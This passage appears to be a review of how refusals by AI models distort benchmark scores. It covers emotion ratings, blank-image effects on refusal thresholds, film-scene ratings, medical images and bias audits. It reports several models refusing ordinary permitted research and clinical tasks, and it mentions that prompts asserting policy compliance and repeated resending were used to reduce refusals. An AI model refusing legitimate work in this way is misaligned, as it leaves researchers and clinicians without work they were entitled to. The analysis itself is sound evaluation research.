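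GPT-4o also named 25 emotions for nearly every portrait. It answered only the prompt that produces chance-level scores and rejected the multi-shot prompt, with which Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the experts. The benchmark therefore has no informative measure of how well GPT-4o reads faces, partly because of this refusal. GPT-4o might have done badly anyway, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored at chance with the multi-shot prompt.

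To find out how much the written replies were hiding, Hallmen and colleagues ran eleven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They kept the portraits, the expert ratings and the agreement measure, but changed how they asked for and read the answers:

1. They asked a separate question for each emotion, in the form "Does this face express X?"
2. They began the model's answer with "Answer:", so that the next token should be "yes" or "no".
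3. They did not let the model write anything further. They read the probability it assigned to each possible next token and added up the variants of "yes" and of "no", such as those with a capital letter.
4. They calculated P(yes) = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)).
5. For each emotion, they ranked the portraits by P(yes) and converted the ranks to the 0–7 scale, so that each level was about as common as in the experts' ratings. They fitted this conversion on half of the portraits and applied it to the other half.

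The results below are averages over the five emotions with the most reliable expert ratings: elation, amusement, anger, surprise and gratitude.

| Comparison | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Models and an expert, from written replies | 0.425 |
| Two experts | 0.468 |
| Models and an expert, from probabilities | 0.553 |

With the new method, all eleven models agreed with an individual expert more closely than a second expert did. The written replies had left out information that the models had. For example, Gemma-4-12B-it listed ten emotions for one portrait but omitted elation, which three of the four experts had marked as present. Its probability of "yes" for elation was only 0.011, but that was higher than for 84 per cent of the portraits, a difference too small for a written list to show.

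About half of the improvement came from asking about one emotion at a time, and the other half from reading a probability instead of a printed answer. Without the conversion to the experts' scale, the improvement shrinks from 0.128 to 0.021. On real photographs of people posing six expressions, average accuracy rose by only 3 percentage points, and two of the eleven models got worse.

Some of the written replies were unreadable here too. Hallmen and colleagues excluded them and reported coverage of 77 to 100 per cent. When they compared the two methods on only the portraits with readable replies, they found nearly the same improvement (0.129), so the missing replies did not cause it.

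### Why this does not recover refusals

Hallmen and colleagues recovered answers that the models had left out or expressed too coarsely. They did not study refusals. They also did not run the commercial models, because the method needs the probabilities of the first token. An evaluator can always read these from an open-weight model, but from a closed one can read only what the company chooses to return. If a filter stops the request before it reaches the model, there are no probabilities to read.

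Even with full access, P(yes) can be misleading when a model is about to refuse. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.000003, "no" 0.000001, and nearly all the rest to words that begin an apology. P(yes) is then 0.75, which looks like a confident answer, although the model was almost certain to write neither word. Hallmen and colleagues guard against this by reporting the "answer mass", the total probability of "yes" and "no". Without the "Answer:" prefix, three reasoning models had an average answer mass below one in a million. In the reported runs, the averages were between 0.798 and 1.

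The prefix might help with refusals in open-weight models because it replaces the words that would normally begin a refusal. But a high answer mass would not prove that the resulting ratings were sound. Gemma-3-4b-it had an answer mass of 0.965 without the prefix, and adding the prefix still raised its agreement with the experts by 0.139. An evaluator would need to compare the recovered ratings with human ratings of the same refused items.

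Asking about one emotion at a time is the part of the method that can also be used with closed models. In a test on 500 portraits, Hallmen and colleagues asked for a single digit from 0 to 7 for each emotion. The printed digits alone reached an agreement of 0.472, compared with about 0.413 for the written lists. Separate questions would also limit the data lost to a refusal, because a model that declined to rate sexual lust could still rate the other 39 emotions.

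### What a blank image does to refusals

Attaching an image can also change whether a model answers, even if the image is blank. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, sent 1,319 harmless but risky-sounding requests and 655 harmful ones to 17 open models. They tested five of the models with reasoning mode both on and off, for 22 settings in total. They sent each request once as text alone and once with a plain white image. None of the requests mentioned an image.

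They measured each setting's refusal threshold as

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where H is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, F is the share of harmless requests it refuses, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve (50 per cent becomes 0, and 84 per cent about 1). A lower c means that the model refuses more readily overall. Using both sets separates this readiness from the model's skill at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

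The blank image clearly shifted the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making it stricter in 10 and looser in 7. The table gives refusal rates for four of them.

| Setting | Harmless requests, text only → blank image | Harmful requests, text only → blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 40.0% → 74.1% | 90.1% → 96.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 50.3% → 77.6% | 96.9% → 98.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 50.8% → 27.8% | 97.5% → 93.4% |
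| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean | 20.9% → 4.8% | 61.8% → 29.3% |

Two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model moved in opposite directions. In most settings, ordinary photographs had much the same effect as the blank image. Filler text of the same length usually did not, but in 4 of the 15 settings with a clear shift in that test, it moved the threshold about as far or farther. A longer prompt can therefore sometimes change refusals too, which may be another reason GPT-4o rejected the multi-shot prompt.

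Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* that refusal in ten open models depends mainly on the text of the request. Zhang and colleagues call this incorrect, but the two sets of results conflict less than that suggests. Li and colleagues also tested harmless requests, but their main table gives blank-image refusal rates only for harmful ones. The models already refused most of those, so the rates could rise only slightly even if the models became stricter. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's refusal rate for harmful requests barely changes in either study, but its rate for harmless ones rises by 27 points.

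This matters to anyone who compares text and image versions of the same test. Suppose a model reads written descriptions of 100 scenes, declines 10 and gets 72 right. It then sees the scenes as pictures, declines 40 and gets 48 right. If refusals count as wrong, its score falls from 72 to 48 per cent, but its score on the scenes it answered is 80 per cent both times. The whole fall could therefore come from extra refusals rather than from a poorer understanding of pictures. The matching 80 per cent scores could also hide a real weakness, if the 30 additional scenes it declined were the ones it would have misread. If a model instead refuses less often when shown pictures, its score on the picture version could look better because it attempts more of the scenes.

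Zhang and colleagues recommend adding a condition with a content-free image to safety evaluations, and the same control would help here. The evaluator would send the written descriptions a second time with a blank image attached. Any change in refusals would come from the presence of an image, and any further change with the real pictures would come from replacing the description with a picture. Zhang and colleagues tested only open models without filters, so the size of the effect on commercial models is unknown. They also could not explain why some settings became stricter and others looser, so an evaluator has to measure the shift for each model instead of applying a standard correction.

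## Rating film scenes: the images and clips with sex that went unrated

In both emotion benchmarks, it is often unclear whether a model refused or the pipeline failed. A film-scene study from the University of Turku in Finland is easier to interpret because the researchers looked at the unrated scenes and found that most showed sex. The study, *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels* (Santavirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a model rates social situations the way people do. Despite the title, the published ratings come from a newer OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, which the researchers ran in May 2025.

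### How the study worked

The researchers used 234 clips, mostly from Hollywood films and about ten seconds long, and two stills from each clip, 468 in all. The model rated the stills and clips on 138 social features, from visible ones such as sitting or crying to inferred ones such as being morally righteous. It could not accept video directly, so the researchers sent eight frames from each clip with a transcript of any speech.

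The comparison ratings came from 2,254 people, with ten rating each feature of each scene. These people did not see two of the features in any scene (coughing or sneezing, and vomiting, urinating or defecating), which left 136 features to analyse.

For each feature, Santavirta and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation between the model's ratings and the human average. Pearson correlation has the same scale as the Spearman correlation in EmoNet-Voice but compares the ratings themselves, not just their order. The table gives the correlations averaged over the 136 features.

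| Comparison | Stills | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with the human average | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| One person with the average of the others | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| One group of five people with another | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The model tracked the human average better than a single person did on 130 features for stills and 116 for clips. Its ratings cost about $100, while the human ratings cost over $10,000. Researchers therefore have a good reason to use the model, but they would have no ratings for the scenes it refuses.

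### Which scenes went unrated

The model usually declined with a short apology in ordinary text. Santavirta and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's content filters, but it looks more like a refusal by the model itself, since the same request sometimes succeeded when resent. They collected five rounds of ratings, resending refused items until further attempts produced no new ratings, and averaged the results. They excluded every still and clip that had no rating from any round.

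The researchers first ran the study with older models and reported those results in a preprint with the same title (Santavirta, Wu and Nummenmaa, 2024). The table compares the missing ratings in the two versions.

| Scenes with no rating | Older models | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stills showing sex | 11 | 12 |
| Stills showing blood | 1 | 2 |
| Still of a man about to hang himself | 0 | 1 |
| Stills of animals, with no people | 3 | 0 |
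| Stills of everyday activities | 7 | 2 |
| **All stills** | **22 of 468 (4.7%)** | **17 of 468 (3.6%)** |
| **Clips** | **0 of 234** | **6 of 234 (2.6%), all showing sex** |

GPT-4.1 refused fewer harmless stills than its predecessor, so a larger share of its refusals involved sex. Some of the older model's missing ratings may not have been safety refusals. For example, a model asked to rate the people in a picture of penguins may decline because there are no people in it.

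GPT-4.1 seems to have refused every sex scene in the study. *GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels* (Suominen, 2026), a master's thesis from the same group, describes the 234 clips one by one, and six of them show people having sex. At two stills per clip, that makes 12 stills of sex. These counts exactly match the numbers of clips and stills that went unrated, though neither work mentions this. Coverage was therefore 96.4 per cent for stills overall and apparently zero for stills of sex.

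As in EmoNet-Face, each request covered all the features at once, so a still of a couple in bed has no rating even for lying down or touching someone. The model would probably have rated those features in another scene.

GPT-4.1 refused to rate a still of a man about to hang himself, but it seems to have rated the same scene as a clip. The still presumably came from the only clip in Suominen's list that shows a hanging, and the model must have rated that clip, because all six unrated clips showed sex. The other frames or the transcript may have made the scene more acceptable.

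Santavirta and colleagues had a similar explanation for why GPT-4 Turbo, the older model, rated every clip. They suspected in 2024 that sending several frames with a transcript had let the sex scenes past the filters, though they also noted that they had used a newer model for clips than for stills. Suominen's results suggest that the model was the main cause. For a study of the emotions that the same clips evoke, the group sent eight frames and a transcript to both GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1. GPT-4 Turbo rated all 234 clips in January 2025, as did another company's model, Grok 4.1, a year later. GPT-4.1 failed on six clips (2.56 per cent).

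The prompt in that study even began by stating that the task "does not violate any OpenAI policies". Without this statement, an evaluator might lose more items to refusals.

### Why the average hides the loss

A loss of 3.6 per cent of the stills can hardly change the result for most features. Whether the model can recognise talking or crying depends very little on 17 pictures out of 468. The few features that do depend on them then have almost no weight in the overall average. Suppose the missing stills lowered the correlation for three sexual features by 0.40 each. The average over all 136 features would fall by only

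(3 × 0.40) / 136 ≈ 0.009.

An average of 0.74 would become 0.73, and a reader would see nothing wrong.

An effect called range restriction can produce a fall of that size in a single feature. A correlation measures how well a model's ratings follow the differences between scenes. If the strongest examples are missing, the remaining scenes differ less, so small errors lower the correlation more. In this invented example, people and a model rate eight stills for sexual content from 0 to 10, and only the last two show sex.

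| Still | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Model | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 9 |

The model's ratings are all within one point of the human average. Over all eight stills, the correlation is 0.97. If the model refuses stills 7 and 8, the correlation over the other six is 0.50, even though their ratings are the same. The average error barely changes, from 0.75 points to 0.67, so reporting it alongside the correlation would help reveal the problem.

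If the model refuses only one of the two sex scenes, the correlation stays at 0.97. One strong example preserves most of the range, so losing the last one lowers the correlation far more than losing the others.

For larger data sets, a standard formula predicts the fall. Let R be the correlation over all items, and let u be the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the human ratings after the refusals, divided by their standard deviation before. The expected correlation over the remaining items is

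r = uR / √(1 − R² + u²R²).

With R = 0.90, halving the spread (u = 0.5) gives r = 0.72, and cutting it to a quarter gives 0.46. The formula assumes that the refusals depend on the human ratings and that the two sets of ratings are linearly related, with equal scatter around the line throughout. The Turku researchers could calculate u for every feature without further ratings from the model, because people had rated the refused scenes too.

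### What happened to the sexual features

The 2024 results only partly fit range restriction. Santavirta and colleagues reported that the older models agreed well with people on sexual features in the clips, all of which had ratings, but only moderately in the stills, where most of the sex scenes had no ratings. However, the correlation for "Nude" in stills was 0.92, the highest of any feature. If there were 12 stills of sex, the older model rated one, and some other scenes may have contained nudity without sex. A few strong cases could have kept the correlation high, as in the invented example.

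GPT-4.1 rated "Sexually aroused" slightly worse than a single person did for stills and considerably worse for clips. Range restriction probably doesn't fully explain this. Santavirta and colleagues excluded the refused scenes from all further analysis, so the narrower range should have lowered the human benchmark too, and by more, since one person's ratings contain more random error than the model's average over five rounds.

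The model therefore seems to have rated the remaining scenes less well than a person would. Santavirta and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's moderation may also have influenced the ratings the model did give for some disturbing scenes. They point to weak results for arousal, harassment and physical aggression. But the model also did badly on whispering, yelling and ignoring someone in the clips, which are not sensitive subjects. Those are hard to judge from eight frames and a transcript, and arousal and aggression may be too.

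The effect of the missing clips is clearest in the brain-imaging part of the study. The researchers had scans of 97 people watching 96 film clips, 87 of which were in the rated set. For each feature, they mapped where brain activity rose and fell with the ratings, once using the human ratings and once using the model's, and correlated the two maps. The table shows how the results changed between the two versions of the study.

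| Similarity of the brain maps | GPT-4 Turbo, all clips rated | GPT-4.1, six clips missing |
|---|---|---|
| Average over features | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Lowest feature | Harassing someone (0.13) | Nude (0.29) |

In the earlier version, only five features fell below 0.50, and "Nude" was not among them. With the newer model, the average rose but "Nude" fell to last place. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers also sent more frames per clip the second time and mapped 136 features instead of 104. Still, the loss of all the sex scenes is the most obvious reason why one feature got so much worse while the others improved.

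How the researchers handled the gaps may have added to the problem. People in the scanner watched the clips without breaks, so the recordings include brain responses to any scenes the model refused to rate. An analyst has to either remove those stretches of the recording or fill in the missing ratings. Filling in a zero would treat a sex scene as one with no nudity. The researchers do not specify which approach they took in the paper's description of the brain analysis.

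Suominen found a much smaller effect for sexual desire, a related feature. GPT-4.1 again failed on six clips, but the brain maps still matched at 0.80 or better. People can feel some desire while watching a kiss or a flirtatious conversation, so the ratings still vary after the sex scenes are gone. Nudity is rare outside those scenes, so losing them would leave very little variation to map. The damage to a feature therefore depends on how much of its range the refused scenes covered, which the number of missing items alone doesn't show.

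### What retrying does

Sending a refused item again can reduce the number of missing ratings, but it does not recover all kinds of items equally. If the model refuses an item with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that the item is still missing after k tries is pᵏ. For five tries:

- with p = 0.8, the chance is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, or about one in three;
- with p = 0.2, the chance is 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0003, or about one in 3,000.

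Suppose a test has 100 explicit stills, each with a refusal probability of p = 0.8 per try, and 100 borderline stills with p = 0.2. After one try, about 80 explicit and 20 borderline stills are missing. After five, the total missing has fallen from 100 to about 33, and probably all of them are explicit. Retrying makes coverage look better but still leaves out the scenes that matter most for range restriction.

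Resending worked well for the older model's borderline clips. In each round, the model initially failed to rate one to four clips, and the researchers obtained all the missing ratings by sending those clips once more.

The sex scenes were different with GPT-4.1. If there were 12 such stills, each with the same chance p of getting no rating on a given try, the chance of getting no ratings at all in five tries per still would be p⁶⁰. For that to happen more often than not, p would have to be at least 0.989. The researchers sent refused stills again within each round, so there were more than 60 tries and p was probably even closer to 1. Extra rounds would have recovered very few ratings. Suominen's study used ten rounds instead of five, and the model still failed to rate six clips.

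The independence assumption may also be wrong. If a filter always returns the same result for the same picture, p is either 0 or 1 for that picture, so retrying is useless. Recording the result of every try would test this and also show how often the model refused the first time. The published 3.6 per cent counts only the stills that never received a rating, so the first-try refusal rate must have been at least as high and was probably higher.

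Refusals can cause a less visible problem when the model refuses an item in most rounds but not all, because the item still gets a score. If the model answers once in five rounds, that score is a single rating instead of an average of five. Santavirta and colleagues found that averaging over more rounds brought the model's ratings closer to people's, so the scores for these borderline scenes are likely to be less accurate than the rest. They could also be too low if the model tends to answer only when it takes a scene to be milder than it is.

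## Reading medical images: refusals that select which questions get answered

The film scenes that GPT-4.1 refused mostly shared a subject. With medical images, a model's refusals may also depend on how hard the questions are. A model that skips the questions it would get wrong will look more accurate than it is. Two 2024 studies of GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, recorded enough detail to check for this. Newer models have replaced GPT-4V, so its refusal rates are only of historical interest.

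### Two early studies of GPT-4V

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A multimodal generative AI copilot for human pathology*, asked GPT-4V to choose a diagnosis from ten options for each of 52 microscope images of human tissue. They presented each image once alone and once with a short clinical summary that gave details such as the patient's age and symptoms. GPT-4V sometimes replied that it could not interpret pathology images and recommended a medical professional. The researchers allowed up to three attempts per question and counted any remaining refusal as wrong.

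The table compares GPT-4V with PathChat, the specialised model that Lu and colleagues built. Some rows are calculated from their published percentages.

| | Image only | Image and clinical summary |
|---|---|---|
| Questions GPT-4V answered | 28 of 52 | 47 of 52 |
| GPT-4V, refusals counted as wrong | 25.0% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4V, answered questions only | 46.4% | 70.2% |
| PathChat, all questions | 78.8% | 90.4% |
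| PathChat, questions GPT-4V answered | 78.6% | 91.5% |
| PathChat, questions GPT-4V refused | 79.2% | 80.0% |

PathChat's lead does not depend on the refusals. If GPT-4V had answered every refused question correctly, it would have scored 71.2 per cent from the images alone and 73.1 per cent with the summaries, both below PathChat's scores.

Refusals affect how useful the clinical summaries appear. The summaries improved GPT-4V's score by 38.5 percentage points when refusals were counted as wrong, but by 23.8 points when only answered questions were counted. Much of the larger improvement therefore comes from the 19 extra questions that GPT-4V answered once it had a summary. The smaller figure does not isolate the effect of the summaries either, because it compares scores on two different sets of questions.

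Lu and colleagues also asked 260 open-ended questions, and GPT-4V refused 38 of them. Two pathologists graded every reply, including the refusals, without knowing which model had written it. They reached agreement on 235 questions. GPT-4V scored 52.3 per cent on these and 59.9 per cent on the 202 of them that it had answered. These percentages imply that the pathologists marked two of the 33 refusals in this set as correct, perhaps because those replies contained some accurate general information.

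The second study, *Evaluating multimodal AI in medical diagnostics* (Kaczmarczyk, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2024), used a larger set of questions, 945 multiple-choice items from a weekly image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The journal's readers had cast over 85 million votes on the answers, and the researchers used the share who got each question right as a measure of its difficulty.

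GPT-4V answered 718 of the questions (76 per cent) and refused the rest, although the prompt told it to act as an expert physician. Readers had been right 50.0 per cent of the time on the questions it answered and 47.6 per cent on those it refused. The answered questions also tended to have smaller images and longer text. The link with text length fits the pathology study, which is stronger evidence because Lu and colleagues added text to the same images. Neither study establishes why text helped. A longer description may make the request look more like an exam question, or let the model answer without relying much on the picture.

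Kaczmarczyk and colleagues counted GPT-4V's 227 missing answers as wrong. The three Claude 3 models answered every question and scored between 58.8 and 59.8 per cent, all higher than GPT-4V. This does not show that GPT-4V was worse at reading the images. Even if it had matched the best Claude model's accuracy on the questions it attempted, it would have got about 430 right and scored only about 45 per cent under this rule.

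### How much selection changes a score

Suppose a test has 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and a model that answered them all would get 80 per cent of the easy ones and 40 per cent of the hard ones right, or 60 per cent overall. If it refuses 10 easy questions and 50 hard ones, and answers the rest at those rates, it gets 92 of 140 right. Its answered-only score is 65.7 per cent, which is too high, and its refusal-as-wrong score is 92 out of 200, or 46 per cent, which is too low.

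The size of the first error depends on two things. Let c be the coverage, A the accuracy on answered questions, and M the accuracy the model would have had on the missing ones. Then

answered-only score − accuracy on the whole test = (1 − c)(A − M).

In the example, c is 0.70, A is 65.7 per cent and M is 46.7 per cent, so the error is 0.30 × 19.0 = 5.7 points. The error is therefore largest when a model skips many questions and those questions are much harder than the rest.

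An evaluator cannot observe M, but people or another model may have answered the same questions. In the quiz study, readers scored 2.4 points lower on the questions that GPT-4V refused. If GPT-4V's score would have dropped by the same amount, its answered-only score is too high by about 0.24 × 2.4 = 0.6 points. For the image-only pathology questions, the estimated error is even smaller, because PathChat did equally well on the ones GPT-4V refused and the ones it answered. For the open-ended questions, the estimate is 2.5 points, because PathChat scored 81.2 per cent on those GPT-4V answered and about 64 per cent on the rest.

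The quiz questions GPT-4V answered were slightly easier than those it declined, but the difference is too small to distort its score much if human difficulty is a fair guide. It may not be, since a picture that is obvious to a doctor can be hard for a model. The small difference is also some evidence against the idea that GPT-4V mainly declined when it was unsure. Kaczmarczyk and colleagues list uncertainty as one possible reason for the missing answers, along with inappropriate images and the privacy of patients in photographs.

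### Sixteen urology images

Chatbots continued to refuse medical images after GPT-4V, but some products refused far more often than others. In *An Exploratory Study*, Yudovich, Mainer and colleagues (2026) tested four chatbots on their public websites in May 2025, using four images each from X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI. ChatGPT and Grok interpreted all 16 images, Microsoft's Copilot declined four, and Google's Gemini declined all 16.

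Each chatbot described each image once as it was and once with a red arrow pointing to the main finding. One of the researchers scored the replies from 1 (completely incorrect) to 5 (complete and accurate), knowing which chatbot had written each. The table gives averages of the published scores. Where a chatbot refused images, the range gives the worst-case bounds on its average, counting every missing score as 1 for the lower bound and as 5 for the upper.

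| Chatbot | Images answered | Average without arrow | Average with arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 16 | 4.00 | 4.31 |
| Grok | 16 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Copilot | 12 | 2.19 to 3.19 | 2.63 to 3.63 |
| Gemini | 0 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |

Without the arrows, Copilot would have done worse than ChatGPT and Grok on this set however it had answered the four images it declined. With the arrows, it could have finished above or below Grok. The test does not show how well Gemini reads medical images. Yudovich and colleagues likewise write that the refusals reflect the platforms' moderation, not a demonstrated inability to analyse the images.

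The study can't support much beyond that. The researchers chose the images for convenience and recorded one reply per image in each condition, so another 16 images, or a second try, might have given a different result. Even Copilot's refusal rate is very uncertain, because four refusals in 16 are compatible with a true rate from about 10 to 50 per cent.

The images Copilot declined do not seem to have been harder than the others. ChatGPT averaged 4.00 without arrows on both the four images Copilot declined and the other 12, and Grok averaged 3.75 on both sets. Sexual content does not explain the refusals either. Copilot declined ultrasound images of a kidney stone, a blocked kidney and a normal bladder, but interpreted one of a hydrocele, a build-up of fluid around a testicle.

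Yudovich and colleagues first compared the chatbots on the 12 images that Copilot answered, then repeated the comparison with each refusal scored as 1. Counting refusals lowered Copilot's median score from 3.5 to 2.5 with arrows and left it at 2.0 without them. They conclude that leaving out refusals understates the practical gap between the products. This holds for someone who needs every image interpreted, but not if the scores are meant to measure ability.

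### Counting every non-answer as wrong

*JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these medical tests, applies the stricter rule throughout, scoring every refusal, unreadable reply, software error and missing result as incorrect. It collects questions from Japan's licensing exams for 11 health professions and tests 21 models on 12,484 of them, including 2,579 with images.

They use this rule because it keeps the number of scored questions the same for every model and prevents a model from improving its score by abstaining on difficult questions. The rule also suits Xun and colleagues' comparison with the official pass marks, because a candidate who leaves an answer blank gets no credit for it.

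Counting refusals as wrong answers mixes a model's medical knowledge with its developer's rules about what it may answer. A model that declines 20 per cent of the questions and gets 90 per cent of the others right scores 72 per cent, the same as one that answers everything and gets 72 per cent right. Better medical training might do little for the first model's score. The rule also counts a server timeout as a wrong diagnosis, though a timeout reflects neither the model's knowledge nor the developer's rules.

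In a separate experiment, Xun and colleagues removed the images from the 2,579 questions to find out how much the models relied on them. GPT-5 then declined 11.2 per cent of the questions and the smaller GPT-5 mini 20.3 per cent, typically explaining that the figure was missing. To check what these refusals meant, the researchers resent 746 of the declined questions and told the models to make their best guess. GPT-5 got 25.0 per cent right and GPT-5 mini 24.5 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent expected from random guessing.

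They concluded that the models had declined because they were genuinely uncertain. The results support this, although the models did slightly better than chance. With 725 usable guesses, that small advantage is probably real, so the text must have helped a little. These replies are abstentions, and the models lose few correct answers when they are scored as wrong.

Even so, the scoring rule affects how much the images appear to help. The table shows how many percentage points the images raise accuracy under three ways of treating the abstentions.

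| Treatment of abstentions | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 22.9 | 23.1 |
| Left out | 17.0 | 12.2 |
| Given the accuracy of the forced guesses | 20.1 | 18.1 |

Counting abstentions as wrong makes the two models look equally dependent on images. Leaving them out makes GPT-5 look more dependent but also removes questions for which the images were probably essential. The third treatment avoids both problems by using a measured value for the missing answers.

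The same check could be useful for safety refusals, but Xun and colleagues did not test it on them. Their models declined because they had no picture, not because the picture was sensitive. If a model declined a clinical photograph and then diagnosed it correctly when told to guess, the refusal would have hidden an ability. However, permission to guess does not address a safety concern, so the model might decline again. The instruction to guess would also have no effect on a filter that blocks the image before it reaches the model.

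### Photographs of intimate areas

Doctors sometimes need to examine body parts that sexual-content filters are designed to detect. *Large language models for dermatological image interpretation* (Cirkel, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 500 photographs of four skin diseases. The five commercial models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gave a diagnosis for every image. The only refusals came from Llama 3.2 90B, an open-weight model from Meta, which declined 91 images, particularly those of intimate areas. The researchers ran it on their own machines, so the refusals most likely came from the model's training rather than a company's filter.

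Cirkel and colleagues counted the refusals as wrong, and the 90B model ranked below Llama 3.2 11B, a much smaller version that answered every question. The answered-only column in the table is calculated from their results.

| Disease | Images | Refused by 90B | 90B, refusals as wrong | 90B, answered only | 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psoriasis | 254 | 50 | 48.4% | 60.3% | 77.6% |
| Vitiligo | 108 | 21 | 61.1% | 75.9% | 63.9% |
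| Erysipelas | 85 | 20 | 44.7% | 58.5% | 36.5% |
| Rosacea | 53 | 0 | 50.9% | 50.9% | 18.9% |
| **All** | **500** | **91** | **50.8%** | **62.1%** | **61.4%** |

Leaving out the refusals reverses the overall ranking, but the two scores then cover different images. To match the smaller model on all 500 images, the 90B model would have needed to diagnose 53 of the 91 images it refused correctly (58 per cent). That is slightly below its accuracy on the images it answered, so the two models may well be about equally accurate on this set. But a disease can look different on the genitals or in skin folds than elsewhere, and the 90B model might have done worse on images of those areas.

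The refusals affect which model did better on only one of the four diseases, vitiligo. The smaller model would still lead on psoriasis if the larger one had diagnosed all 50 refused images correctly, and the larger model leads on erysipelas and rosacea even when its refusals are counted as wrong.

The study also suggests that Gemini's refusals in the urology test came from the product rather than from the model's lack of ability. In December 2024, Cirkel and colleagues sent their images to two versions of Gemini 1.5 through Google's API, and neither declined any. Five months later, Gemini 1.5 declined every image in the urology test, which used its public website. The two tests used different kinds of images, and Google may have changed its rules between them. Still, an evaluator who used only the website might have wrongly concluded that the model could not interpret medical images.

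A filter based on anatomy would remove some diseases from a test almost completely and leave others untouched. *Radiomics analysis for the early diagnosis of common sexually transmitted infections* describes a set of clinical photographs by body site. The genitals appear in 127 of 145 images of lichen sclerosus, a chronic skin disease. The genitals or anus appear in 57 of 143 images of early syphilis and in none of the 61 images of tinea, a fungal infection. A filter that blocked all genital and anal images would leave 12 per cent of the lichen sclerosus images, 60 per cent of the syphilis images and all of the tinea images. A score based only on answered images would then indicate very little about lichen sclerosus, and the 18 remaining images would not show the disease at its usual site.

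Commercial models sometimes block images on this basis. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), a study of the emotions that pictures evoke, found that GPT-4.1 blocked erotic scenes, nudity and exposed intimate parts. Gemini 2.5 Flash also blocked severe wounds, exposed entrails and accident victims. These were not clinical photographs, and the models might have responded differently to a request with a medical purpose. But if the filters treat medical images the same way, an evaluation of wound assessment could lose its most serious cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with GPT-4.1.

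How designers define a filter's forbidden category partly determines whether the filter blocks a clinical photograph. The definitions in *SafeVision* (2025), a research system for filtering images, cover any image of adult genitals or a naked female breast, as well as body lesions and "ugly scars". Read literally, they include many ordinary photographs from a dermatology or breast clinic. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests whether filters can follow different policies, and one of its policies blocks exposed genitals or female nipples unless the image is in a medical or educational context.

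Such an exemption only works if the filter can detect the medical context. This is easy for a labelled surgical reference, but a close-up of a rash taken on a patient's phone may contain nothing that marks it as medical. Textbook images would then be the most likely to get through, and they tend to show a disease in its clearest form. This could make the remaining test easier than the original, even though the filter had no information about difficulty.

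## Refusals lost at the scoring stage: bias audits and AI graders

Evaluators can also lose refusals when they decide which replies to score and how. The studies that most directly measure how discarding refusals changes results used only text. Their findings still apply to multimodal models, because those models also usually reply in text and evaluators score the replies in similar ways.

### A bias audit without its refusals

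A bias audit tests whether a model treats groups of people differently. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models the same questions about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. In 360 responses, the models explained how they would feel about situations such as renting a room to the person. In another 360, they recommended what to do in cases such as a request for housing assistance.

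Auditors often discard refusals before scoring, since a reply like "I can't assist with that request" contains no opinion to score. Kashif and colleagues searched for three common refusal phrases and for replies under 50 characters, then checked many of the matches by hand. Among the 720 responses from Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Mistral, they found 154 refusals, all from Llama 3.1.

| Llama 3.1's refusals | North Korean prompts | American prompts | Ratio |
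|---|---|---|---|
| How it would feel | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.15 |
| What to do | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 |

Discarding the refusals hides this disparity, which is entirely in how often Llama refused to answer. On the question of what to do, only two of its 60 replies about North Koreans would be left to score. If both were fair and polite, the audit would find nothing wrong.

The filter also changes the mix of models being scored. After filtering, Llama accounts for 27 of the 147 recommendations about Americans but only 2 of the 122 about North Koreans. Comparing the two groups therefore partly means comparing output from three models with output that comes almost entirely from two.

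The size of the disparity may not hold for other models, since the researchers ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They also point out that prompts about North Korea may trigger refusals because of sanctions rather than nationality itself. But a filter would hide an uneven refusal rate whatever its cause.

### Scoring the refusals instead

Kashif and colleagues kept the refusals and scored them like any other reply, using seven instruments. Bias-Lexicon and HurtLex are word lists, toxic-bert is a classifier trained on toxic comments, and the other four are language models asked to judge whether a response is biased. The table gives each instrument's result for North Korean prompts divided by its result for American ones, first without the refusals and then with them. A ratio above 1 means the instrument measured more bias in responses about North Koreans.

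| Instrument | How it would feel | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon | 2.16 → 1.95 | 0.98 → 0.81 |
| HurtLex | 0.79 → 1.18 | 0.92 → 1.50 |
| Llama 3.1 as grader | 2.38 → 2.03 | 6.19 → 4.88 |
| Mistral as grader | 4.96 → 3.78 | flagged nothing |

The remaining three instruments could not separate the groups. Toxic-bert flagged none of the refusals, and two versions of Gemma 3 flagged most responses of every kind.

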